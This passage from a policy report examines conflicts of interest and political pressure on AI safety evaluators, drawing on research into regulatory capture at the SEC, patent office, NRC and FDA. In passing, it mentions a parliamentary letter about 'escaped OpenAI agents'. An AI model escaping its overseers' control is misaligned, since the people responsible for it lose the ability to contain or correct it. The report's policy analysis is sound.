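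Another American idea is to license private verifiers and let them compete. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, an advocate's account of the plan, the government sets safety standards, licensed organisations check whether AI systems meet them, and developers join voluntarily in return for a recognised mark and more legal certainty. This separates writing the rules from applying them, but a developer would presumably still pick its verifier, and verifiers would compete for developers much as rating agencies compete for borrowers. According to Airia's *Who Are Independent Verification Organizations and What Do They Audit?*, a House draft bill from June 2026 would instead require large developers to be audited twice a year by auditors licensed by the states. If a developer could use an auditor from any state, it might look for the state with the easiest licences, and states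 would have the same reason to be lenient as the bank supervisors did.

Britain's plan does the least about incentives. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published under the previous government, mainly aims to grow an industry. It counts 524 companies that offer AI assurance (tests, audits and similar checks) and expects the market to grow from about £1 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI come down. Its measures include work towards a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills assessors need and an £11 million innovation fund. These could make assessors more competent, and a code might embarrass the worst assessors.

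| Proposal | Who would choose the evaluator | Who would pay | Could a developer avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | The clearinghouse | Developers, through a common fee | Yes, by not joining |
| Tech Policy Press | The fund | The fund | Yes, unless a law required it |
| Brundage and colleagues | Probably the developer, on standard terms | Undecided | Yes, until a law or a large customer required it |
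| Fathom | Probably the developer, from a licensed list | Probably the developer | Yes, by not joining |
| British roadmap | The customer for the audit | The customer for the audit | Yes |

Under the roadmap, British assessors would depend on customers who can replace them, in a market the government wants to be large and competitive. The independent verification that MPs called for in November would require something closer to the clearinghouse, with a legal duty to take part. Britain could try this cheaply by having AISI, which sells nothing to developers, assign private assessors to the less sensitive tests and repeat a sample of their work.

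## Staff who move between overseers and firms

An overseer that takes no money from firms may still employ people who hope to work for them. Beim suspected that many of the bank examiners he studied in New York had this hope. The movement of staff between overseers and firms, in either direction, is called the revolving door. Researchers disagree about how the hope of a job at a firm affects officials while they are in office.

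### What the hope of a job might do

The usual suspicion is that officials go easy on a firm in exchange for a job later, which economists call "quid pro quo" or "rent seeking". De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe needs an explicit agreement, whereas officials who want a job only have to notice whom the industry has hired before. Protecting whistleblowers can help expose bribery, but without an explicit agreement there may be nothing for them to report.

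The "human capital" hypothesis is more optimistic. If firms hire former officials for their skill, an ambitious official should work hard and be strict to demonstrate that skill.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, describe a "regulatory schooling" hypothesis that they credit to their editor. Officials may prefer complicated rules because firms will later pay for people who understand them. The public would then suffer from needless complexity rather than leniency.

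| Hypothesis | How officials behave | What the data should show |
|---|---|---|
| Quid pro quo | Lenient towards likely employers | Softer decisions for the firm that later hires the official, especially when firms are recruiting |
| Human capital | Strict and careful | Better or tougher work from people who leave than from those who stay |
| Regulatory schooling | In favour of complicated rules | More people joining and leaving the overseer when regulation is intense |

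The same official can fit more than one row, for example by being strict with every firm except the one they hope to join.

### Lawyers who sue and supervisors who inspect

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers treated three things as signs of toughness: high damages, a referral for criminal proceedings, and charges against the company's chief executive personally.

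SEC lawyers who left for law firms won higher damages in cases that involved damages, but otherwise got similar results to their colleagues. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Going from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile on that measure was associated with 28% higher damages, and made criminal proceedings 6.8% more likely and charges against the chief executive 7.4% more likely. This fits the human capital hypothesis, since a firm that fights the SEC wants lawyers who know how to win such cases. However, the published version, *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015), reports some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington and in cases where the defence firm employed more former SEC lawyers.

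The study's main weakness is that it covers only cases the SEC decided to bring. An official can most safely do a firm a favour earlier, by letting a complaint drop. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before litigation began. The SEC's failure over Madoff would not show up in data like these, because the agency didn't sue him until he had confessed. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, thought the limitations "too great to allow for meaningful conclusions". That seems a little harsh, as the results do count against the simple view that lawyers who plan to leave are soft in court.

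Lucca and his co-authors collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators over some 25 years. More people left for the private sector in periods and states with many severe enforcement actions, and even more joined the regulators. If leniency earned people jobs, fewer should have moved to banks when their agency was strict. The researchers read this pattern as support for regulatory schooling, but they call their evidence "naïve to some extent". They counted enforcement actions and had no measure of how complicated the rules were. A bank in trouble with its regulator might also want a former examiner to help it recover. Total job moves also don't show whether a particular examiner went easy on a particular bank.

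Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied what happened at financial firms after they hired former regulators as executives or directors between 2001 and 2015. According to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, 31% of the 994 firms in Shive and Forster's sample had at least one such person. In the quarter after the hire, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average. There was no such fall when the new executive came from an agency that didn't regulate the firm. Shive and Forster concluded that firms often hire former regulators because they need to reduce their risks, perhaps after a regulator has told them to.

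They also found little sign of fewer enforcement actions or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire. But their data covered only public enforcement, and most of what bank supervisors demand is confidential, so the data would not show whether an examiner had quietly dropped a finding. They claim only that any exchange of favours "is not flagrant".

### Patents, credit ratings and cancer drugs

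The best evidence of favours to future employers comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Many of its examiners leave after a few years for law firms that file patent applications for inventors. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched more than a million applications with the examiners who decided them and with the examiners' later employers. Examiners who left had granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. The office assigns applications within each specialty more or less at random, so these examiners weren't just choosing the easy ones.

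Tabakovic and Wollmann give several reasons to doubt that firms were simply hiring examiners who already liked their work. The same examiners also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same postal area as their eventual employer, which were presumably also places they might have worked. They favoured firms near their old universities too, while examiners who stayed at the office didn't. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Patents granted to a future employer were also worse by a common measure of quality, since later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often.

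Favours were unusually easy to do at the patent office, because the supervisors who have to approve junior examiners' decisions are busy and mostly sign whatever they receive. Tabakovic and Wollmann also could not tell whether the prospect of a better job made examiners work harder in general, so they don't recommend a ban.

*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared credit rating analysts' ratings with those of other agencies and found that analysts inflated the ratings of firms they were about to join. It found no inflation in the same analysts' ratings of other firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

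Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, followed 245 analysts at Moody's and the 24,406 ratings they gave to securitized debt between 2000 and 2009. Kempf measured accuracy using later corrections by a separate team at Moody's. Investment banks were 78% more likely to hire an analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products. Analysts also became more accurate when their chances of such a job improved. But an analyst who was optimistic about one bank's deals was more likely to get a job at that bank. According to ProMarket, analysts' ratings of their future employers' securities got worse in their last year at Moody's. Kempf's explanation is that almost every rating is a chance to show skill, while only a few can please a particular employer.

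The best-known figures on drug regulators don't help to choose between the hypotheses. The physicians Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad searched for 55 FDA reviewers who had worked on approvals of cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010 (Mezher 2016, *FDA and the Public Interest*). By early 2016, 27 were still at the agency, 15 worked or consulted for industry, and eight could not be traced. Bien and Prasad recorded where the reviewers went but not how they had judged drugs. They also had no names from rejected applications, because the FDA keeps those documents secret (KFF Health News, *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*). Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, told KFF that so many people check each decision that one reviewer would struggle to do a company a favour. If he is right, FDA reviewers have much less scope for favours than patent examiners,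 however many reviewers end up in industry.

### Why the studies disagree

Differences in what the next employer gains explain much of the disagreement. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC gets little lasting benefit from a lawyer who was weak in court, because it is hiring someone to win cases. A patent firm benefits directly from every patent an examiner grants it, and has little use for skill at rejecting applications. Officials are therefore more likely to be lenient when their decisions directly help a possible employer and few other people can judge those decisions.

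Most studies report averages, which can hide a favour to one firm. Suppose that, in the earlier invented example, each of five developers made 20 of the 100 dangerous models and 180 of the 900 safe ones. The first evaluator, the sound overseer of that example, catches 80% of the dangerous models from every developer. A second evaluator works harder and catches 85% at four of the developers, but hopes to join the fifth and catches only 50% there. The second evaluator still catches 78% overall, so the two look almost equally good. But a model from the fifth developer that passes has about a 5.5% chance of being dangerous under the second evaluator, compared with 2.3% under the first.

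The studies offer less evidence about people who arrive from industry. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in toughness between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and the rest. Kempf found much the same for 52 analysts who had previously worked at investment banks. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but they too are averages and may not hold for someone who has to judge a former employer.

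### AI evaluators and their next jobs

People who can test frontier models well often learned how at one of the few companies that build them. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became AISI's chief scientist. Jade Leung, who became AISI's chief technology officer, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, also came from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, moved in the other direction and joined Anthropic in 2025. These moves are not evidence that anyone softened a finding.

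The hope of a job with a developer probably makes evaluators stricter in part of their work. Developers employ people to find weaknesses in their models before criminals do, so an evaluator who finds a serious one gives the company a good reason to hire them. The SEC's lawyers have a similar incentive.

Evaluators are closer to patent examiners when they have to decide what a result means. They choose whether a weakness counts as serious, whether to spend another week on a suspicious result, and how to word the summary that politicians will read. The developer gains from leniency in each of these decisions and often sees the draft before anyone else. Kempf told ProMarket that her findings apply to public bodies only where outsiders can see how well individuals perform and where personal reputation matters. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, so developers may be almost the only outsiders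 who can see how good its evaluators are, and developers are also the evaluators' likely future employers.

Staff could also have an incentive to make rules complex, which is known as regulatory schooling. CAISI helps industry write standards, and someone who helped write a complicated testing standard could later charge developers for help meeting it. Developers would need less of that help with a short standard that set clear thresholds.

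Senior politicians and their aides also move to AI companies, which value their contacts and knowledge of government. Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister when Britain set up AISI, now advises Anthropic and Microsoft. George Osborne, a former chancellor, works for OpenAI. ACOBA, the committee that vetted such jobs, warned in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that people could reasonably fear the appointment would give the company unfair access and influence. Sunak confirmed he would not advise on specific British policies. In *Advice Letter Liam Booth Smith External Affairs Anthropic*, about a former Downing Street official, ACOBA judged that a gap of more than eleven months and a change of government reduced the risk that his knowledge would unfairly help Anthropic.

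### Matt Clifford at ARIA and Anthropic

The most public dispute of 2026 concerned Matt Clifford, who wanted to hold a job at Anthropic while chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. He had chaired ARIA since 2022. He also wrote the British government's AI action plan and helped to build the taskforce that became AISI. ARIA is not an overseer, since it doesn't test models for the public, but much of its work involves AI. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported that ARIA also holds a commercial licence with Anthropic.

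On 2 September Anthropic's appointment of Clifford became public. He was to manage its relations with governments outside North America, and he intended to remain ARIA's chair. Two days later Chi Onwurah, the science committee's chair, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in her letter to the AI minister about the escaped OpenAI agents. In the letter, which the House of Commons published, she asked four things about Clifford's position:

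- how the government had made sure that people could have confidence in ARIA's independence;
- what assessment it had made before it let Clifford keep the post;
- what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic;
- whether a conflict could ever be too serious for recusal, which means staying out of the decisions it affects.

Clifford announced on 7 September that he would step down so that his new job would not distract from ARIA's work. He agreed to the government's request to stay until 6 November while it looked for a successor. Onwurah said he was right to step down but that "important questions remain" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*).

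In a letter to the committee on 18 September, the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), replied that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and had assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. In August they agreed that Clifford would stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and that the company must not gain from what he learned at ARIA. After the resignation, the department tightened the terms for his last two months. ARIA was barred from agreeing any partnership with Anthropic and had to report every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

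McDonald answered Onwurah's questions about safeguards better than her other questions. He named the code that officials applied but did not explain why they thought recusal would be enough. He also gave no example of a conflict that recusal could not solve, though that was her most useful question. He did say that he had asked officials to consider ways to strengthen the department's procedures.

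Nobody has accused Clifford of doing anything improper. Anthropic said he had no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company and could not see them. But a chair can recuse himself only from decisions that someone recognises as a conflict of interest. A decision to fund research on cheaper chips, for instance, could help Anthropic without anyone at the meeting mentioning the company. The problem would be worse at AISI, because nearly everything it does affects the few companies it tests.

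### Rules, and what they cost in experts

Cooling-off periods make people wait before they take certain jobs or deal with their old agency, but often let them help a new employer in other ways. After Robert Khuzami left as the SEC's head of enforcement, he could not appear before the agency for a year on behalf of his new law firm's clients, but he could advise the firm behind the scenes (POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*). A waiting period also doesn't directly limit what officials do before they leave. It only delays any reward for it, though in AI a year's delay is a serious drawback for an evaluator, because much of what they know will be out of date by then.

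For the same reason, a strict rule might put good people off. AISI appoints some specialists for only 24 months, so a one-year wait afterwards would take up the third year after they joined. PBS reported that Amit Seru, who co-wrote the study of bank regulators' careers, thinks locking the revolving door would be devastating for agencies that already struggle to keep talented staff. In his data, the share of recruits to bank regulators who stayed at least three years fell from about 88% for those who joined in 1988 to 64% for those who joined two decades later. None of the studies above tested a ban, however, so they don't show how many experts an AI institute would lose.

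Kempf suggests a narrower ban, on moves to firms whose products the analyst has recently rated. This would work for an AISI evaluator who had tested one company's models, but a biologist who tests every company's models could not join any of those companies. AISI could avoid this by assigning people to particular developers, though they might then grow too close to the developer they worked with. The European Medicines Agency decides case by case. According to Mezher, departing staff must report new jobs for two years, and the agency's director can forbid work related to what they did in their last three years there.

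Recusal excludes fewer experts and is more useful for an evaluator than for a chair. An evaluator who comes from OpenAI could test other companies' models for the first year or two. AISI, with more than 100 technical staff, can probably manage this, but CAISSI may have only one person with a given skill. Evaluators should also stop working on a company's models as soon as they discuss a job with it. American law already requires something like this of federal officials. But patent examiners subject to that law still favoured firms that never hired them, so a rule that applies only once job talks begin comes too late to remove the whole incentive.

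Shares in a former employer are a simpler problem. An evaluator who still owns them could lose a lot of money by reporting a dangerous flaw, and may have more at stake than an auditor who fears losing a contract. The institute should require new staff to sell such shares, or keep them away from that company's models until they do. Unlisted shares can be difficult to sell, and someone who expects the price to multiply may refuse the public job instead. The American government lets officials who have to sell postpone the capital gains tax, which removes part of the cost.

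Disclosure helps other people find favours, though it doesn't prevent them by itself. After the financial crisis, Congress made rating agencies report when analysts left for firms they had rated, and review those analysts' work. Those reports made Cornaggia and her co-authors' study possible. AISI could similarly publish where its evaluators came from and where they went, except for those whose work is secret. When an evaluator joins a developer, colleagues could repeat a sample of the tests that person ran on the developer's models in the last year. An evaluator who expected this would have less reason to be lenient and would still be free to take the job.

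Better still, an institute could give its best testers reasons to stay. It could offer them permanent senior posts and let them publish under their own names, so that their reputation didn't depend on what developers thought of them. But someone who left a developer five years ago may no longer know how it trains its models, so AISI will probably always need some staff who have recently come from developers and some who will soon go back.

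One rule for everybody would therefore be a mistake. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), a summary of research on 6,430 leaders of large American companies, argues that limits should vary with the agency and the job a person moves to. For AI institutes, it would make sense to require disclosure, recusal and the sale of shares from all evaluators, but a year's wait only from the few people who sign off findings or negotiate access with developers. The institute could pay them while they wait. If five such people left AISI each year, each earning £145,000, the top of its advertised range for technical managers, this would cost £725,000 plus pensions, about 1% of its budget.

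## Independence from government

Rules about jobs and shares may stop an AI institute's staff from favouring developers, but they don't protect the institute from the government that pays for it. A minister who wants cheap electricity or a national lead in AI may dislike an unfavourable finding as much as the developer does, and can often dismiss the person who signed it.

An overseer is politically independent if the politicians in office cannot change its findings or punish it for them. That takes four things:

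- protected appointments, so that its head serves a fixed term and keeps the job after an unwelcome finding;
- secure funding, which the government cannot cut in response to one;
- freedom to publish anything that isn't a genuine secret;
- a mandate that doesn't include promoting the industry.

One safeguard of independence is not much use without the others. An agency head whom nobody can dismiss will still struggle if a minister's office has to approve every report.

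An independent overseer can still be accountable. Auditors can check its spending, courts can overturn its unlawful decisions, and legislators can question its head or rewrite its mandate. They do this openly and mostly after the overseer has reached its findings, unlike a minister who privately phones the overseer about a report it hasn't finished.

Blocking publication can do as much harm as bad testing. If officials quietly block half of an overseer's warnings, the public is no better protected than if developers had ignored half of them. In the earlier invented example, ignoring half the warnings raised the risk from 2.3% to about 6.4%.

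### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to run the American nuclear programme, including bomb production. In 1954 it opened nuclear power to private companies and told the commission both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. For the next twenty years, the five-member commission funded reactor research, urged electricity companies to build reactors, and decided whether those reactors were safe.

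This made some sense at first, because hardly anyone outside the commission understood reactors. It worked less well as reactors got bigger. If a large pipe broke, emergency water had to reach the fuel before it melted, but in small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the water escaped first. At the commission's long hearings on its emergency cooling rules, some of its own experts testified that they doubted the rules. Its safety staff couldn't simply order more tests, because the division that developed new reactors controlled the research money.

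Critics argued that a commissioner who found a reactor unsafe was also reporting a failure of the commission's own programme. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a licence reflected the evidence or the wish to build, so even a sound decision gave them little reassurance. If separate bodies promoted and regulated nuclear power, they would have to argue in public when safety and growth conflicted. Many supporters of nuclear power also wanted the split. The industry needed a regulator that people believed, and President Nixon wanted one agency to lead energy research during the oil crisis.

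Congress abolished the commission in 1974. Its research and promotion went to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, and its regulation went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). No more than three of the NRC's five commissioners could belong to one party. They served staggered five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The NRC had its own research office, so regulators no longer had to ask the promoters for safety experiments. In March 1979 the NRC ordered five reactors shut down because of an error in the earthquake calculations for their pipes.

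Two weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the NRC, where many staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission. Still, the United States had a separate regulator almost forty years before Japan did. Japan's regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and was separated from it only after the Fukushima accident.

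### The NRC since May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules. His order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), gives the administration's reasons. Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed. The NRC has authorised far fewer since, and only two of those have entered commercial operation. It charges applicants by the hour, so a slow review brings in more money. The administration also accuses the NRC of guarding against the most remote risks while ignoring the harm, such as pollution, from other sources of electricity.

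The last argument is serious, because nobody blames a regulator for deaths from a coal plant that kept running because a reactor wasn't built. But the NRC was only part of the reason reactor construction stopped. Electricity companies cancelled dozens of reactors in the 1970s and 1980s because demand grew more slowly than expected and construction costs rose.

Under the order, the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". The order attributes this to Congress, but the 2024 law it quotes calls only for regulation that is efficient and does not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power. A regulator can refuse an unsafe reactor without failing in a duty not to obstruct, but if it must also facilitate nuclear power, each refusal counts partly as a failure, as it did for the Atomic Energy Commission.

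Other parts of the order affect how the NRC reaches decisions. The agency must decide on a new reactor within 18 months, with a cap on the hourly fees it can recover. It must cut staff overall, though the licensing teams may grow, and shrink the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reviews the agency's safety work, to the legal minimum. The order also tells the NRC to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk, and in the same paragraph calls that assumption flawed. Scientists disagree about very low doses, but an independent regulator would normally reach its own conclusion.

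Three weeks later, on 13 June, Trump removed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman whom he had first appointed in 2020. He gave none of the reasons that the 1974 law requires. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations are more effective when their leaders row in the same direction.

By September 2026 the rewrite covered 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter to the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, from two senior Democrats, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They were most worried by the NRC's proposal to drop a 50-year-old requirement that nuclear plants and hospitals keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limit. In McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026), Nieh says that the change removes ambiguity without lowering safety standards,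 and that the limits will stay the same. But Kaptur and Murray point out that the proposal would let companies average workers' doses over several years and, in some circumstances, apply for higher limits for the public.

In October the NRC finalised its first major change to reactor rules under the order. Companies seeking a commercial licence can now use evidence from reactors tested by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. The Department of Energy inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's role of promoting nuclear energy, so the promoters' evidence will again play a larger part in licensing. The order said reviewers shouldn't revisit risks that those departments had already dealt with, but the NRC seems to have kept more of its own judgement than that. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still meet all of the NRC's requirements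 and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

None of this proves that American reactors have become less safe, and it may take years to find out. In June, Nieh defended the NRC's autonomy at an energy conference by saying "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). He may be right, and a regulator that learns to work faster may be just as careful. But the public has less reason to assume so than it had in 2024, because commissioners now know they can lose their jobs for disagreeing with the administration.

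### The Supreme Court's ruling on dismissals

The law appeared to forbid Trump from removing Hanson when he did so, but a year later it probably no longer did. The change came from a case about Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat on the Federal Trade Commission, whom Trump had removed because her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling a precedent that had protected the heads of independent commissions since 1935.

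Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove anyone who uses it. An agency uses that power when it makes binding rules, punishes companies or sues them. The ruling covers only the Federal Trade Commission, but the NRC also makes binding rules and enforces them against companies. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed nuclear energy among the subjects that Congress and past presidents had kept at a distance from party politics.

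The Federal Reserve is an exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court upheld the Fed governors' protection from removal on the same day, because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". The people in charge of supervising many of the largest banks therefore still have protection that those in charge of regulating reactors probably lack.

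A president's power to dismiss officials matters even if he rarely uses it. In Clark, Cheuk and Farah's *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (2026), the law professor Jody Freeman recalls that federal energy regulators resisted Trump's efforts to favour coal in his first term. She strongly doubts they would do so now. Lower-ranking staff may also become more cautious, because the government has moved tens of thousands of civil service posts into a category with much weaker protection from dismissal.

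### The FDA under Makary and after

The FDA never had the NRC's legal protection. It belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services, and a president can replace its commissioner at any time. Its independence has depended on custom. Politicians of both parties mostly left decisions about particular drugs to its scientists, but in 2011 Kathleen Sebelius, President Obama's health secretary, overruled the agency when it wanted to let girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription.

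Marty Makary, a surgeon at Johns Hopkins University, became FDA commissioner in March 2025. By July the agency had lost some 3,500 employees, according to BioSpace's *After most damaging period in FDA history*. The health department said the cuts would streamline administration and spare drug reviewers and factory inspectors. But Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA in Trump's first term, said the loss of long-serving staff "starts to impact review decisions" (AJMC). The drug centre, the FDA's largest division, had six directors in a year, PBS reported. One of them, the cancer specialist Richard Pazdur, clashed with Makary over drug reviews and announced his retirement after three weeks (Global News).

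The administration mainly defended replacing the FDA's senior officials as a remedy for capture, arguing that the agency had become too close to drug companies. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has said so for years. Makary and Vinay Prasad, who ran the vaccines division, also gave scientific reasons for some of their decisions. In May 2025 they announced that the agency would limit COVID-19 vaccines to people over 64 or at high risk, and would ask manufacturers for more studies in healthy younger people. They argued that there was no good evidence that repeated boosters helped that group, and that other rich countries already had similar limits.

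Their handling of Moderna's flu vaccine is harder to defend. Early in 2026 the FDA refused to review it, objecting to the comparison group in one of the company's studies. STAT reported that Prasad had overruled a team of career scientists who thought the application was ready for review. Days later the agency reversed itself and accepted the application, according to Michigan Public's *FDA commissioner resigns after tumultuous tenure* (2026). Prasad also planned to overhaul vaccine approval based on an analysis of deaths that the FDA had still not published in May 2026. A dozen former commissioners said the plan would "undermine the public interest".

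Makary resigned on 12 May, and the most likely reason, a dispute over vaping, suggests that he didn't simply do what politicians wanted. NBC reported, from one anonymous source, that he had refused to support authorising a fruit-flavoured vape (Daily Intake's *Kyle Diamantas to Serve as Acting FDA Commissioner*, 2026). Axios' *Makary's exit creates new uncertainty at FDA* (2026) describes tension with the White House over his efforts to block Trump's plans for vaping, and quotes a Democratic senator who hoped others would follow his example. Trump said only that Makary "was having some difficulty".

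The vape and vaccine disputes suggest that political pressure is less predictable than pressure from industry. Firms nearly always want approval, but politicians may want regulators to be lenient with one product and strict with another, so people can't correct for political influence by assuming that every decision is too soft. The unpredictability also hurts companies. The head of the biotechnology industry's trade group complained of "shifting standards for drug approvals".

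The FDA has had no permanent commissioner since. Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer who ran its food programme, took over in May. In August Trump chose Heidi Overton, a White House aide, but withdrew her name in November when Republican senators wavered (Scripps News' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support*, 2026), which showed that the Senate can still block a nominee. On 30 November Kennedy announced that Sara Brenner, one of his advisers and a former deputy head of the agency, would temporarily replace Diamantas. Kennedy wrote that she "knows the FDA and understands how to get things done". Bettelheim (2026), in *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA chief*, calls her a vaccine sceptic and takes the choice as a sign of how far Kennedy's agenda will drive the agency's decisions. Both may be right, but an acting head whom a minister can replace by announcement would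 find it hard to refuse that minister's demands.

### CAISSI and the White House

The American AI institute has even less protection. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman then took over as acting director while also running NIST, the institute's parent.

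Its reporting lines have changed too. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office had asked developers the month before to keep new models from AISI. In about April, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect people who still work at the centre, told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

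ABC News reports that critics fear officials will soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has identified a case of this, but CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders have almost no way to tell whether it has happened.

Supporters say closeness to the White House would give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that the reason for the move was coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The claim about influence is plausible, because CAISI can't stop a model itself. Its findings matter only if someone powerful reads them, and a developer is more likely to respond to the White House than to NIST. But the White House could read every report without managing the people who write them. If the centre sent its findings to the president's advisers and to Congress on the same day, the advisers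 would lose only the chance to change them before Congress saw them.

The change is also mostly informal. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates AI policy, has no legal authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. So no statute defines what the force's leaders may ask of CAISSI or what CAISSI's staff may refuse.

CAISI's mandate is itself a problem, because the agency both tests American firms' models and defends those firms' interests abroad, a mix of jobs much like the Atomic Energy Commission's. It also tests Chinese models for a government that wants American ones to win, so its comparisons between the two call for more caution than its measurements of a single model.

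The most sensitive tests may soon happen elsewhere. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified assessment of models' cyber abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the head of the National Security Agency would both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outsider able to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. These centres take no money from developers but depend on the Defense Department, so they would be a better check on developers than on the government.

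### AISI inside a government department

The British institute has had a calmer year but has little more legal protection. AISI is a directorate of a government department, and no act of Parliament defines its duties or guarantees its existence. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they also narrowed its remit, announcing that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They may have been right to concentrate on the gravest dangers, but they needed only a press release to change its mandate, and a later minister could drop cyberattacks the same way.

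AISI's staff are somewhat better protected than CAISSI's leaders, because British civil servants must be politically impartial and a minister can't simply sack one over an inconvenient result. Ministers can still reorganise the institute, leave posts empty or cut its budget. Publication also partly depends on them. The public read the AISI directors' November warning because Prime Minister Burnham asked them to publish it, and under a different prime minister it might have gone unpublished.

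Britain already has a model for protecting a small body of experts. Since 2010 the Office for Budget Responsibility has produced the economic forecasts that the Treasury used to write. A 2011 act gives it complete discretion over how it does this work, and the chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss its chair. Ministers still set taxes, and have to explain themselves if the office's forecasts embarrass them. The office's leaders are also still accountable. Its chair resigned in December 2025 after it accidentally released its Budget forecast early.

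| | Head's job | Funding | Publication | Promotes the industry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | No protection | $10 million a year | Has stopped | Yes |
| AISI | Ordinary civil service rules | Ministers decide | Frequent, but with no legal guarantee | Its department does |
| Office for Budget Responsibility | MPs must agree to a dismissal | Treasury sets it several years ahead | The law requires it | No |

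A similar law for AISI would have only minor drawbacks. Ministers couldn't redirect the institute as quickly when a new danger appeared, and its managers would spend more time on formal duties.

### Unelected experts and elected politicians

Roberts's opinion contains the main democratic objection to this independence. Decisions about how much radiation a worker may receive, or how dangerous an AI model can be and still be sold, put people at risk. Those people should be able to punish whoever makes the wrong decision, and they can vote out a president but not a commissioner. When presidents control their agencies, Roberts writes, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He adds that officials who escape the president's control often come under the influence of Congress instead. James Burnham, a lawyer who served in both Trump administrations, told NPR that he doesn't think "there is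 such a thing as an independent agency" (Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

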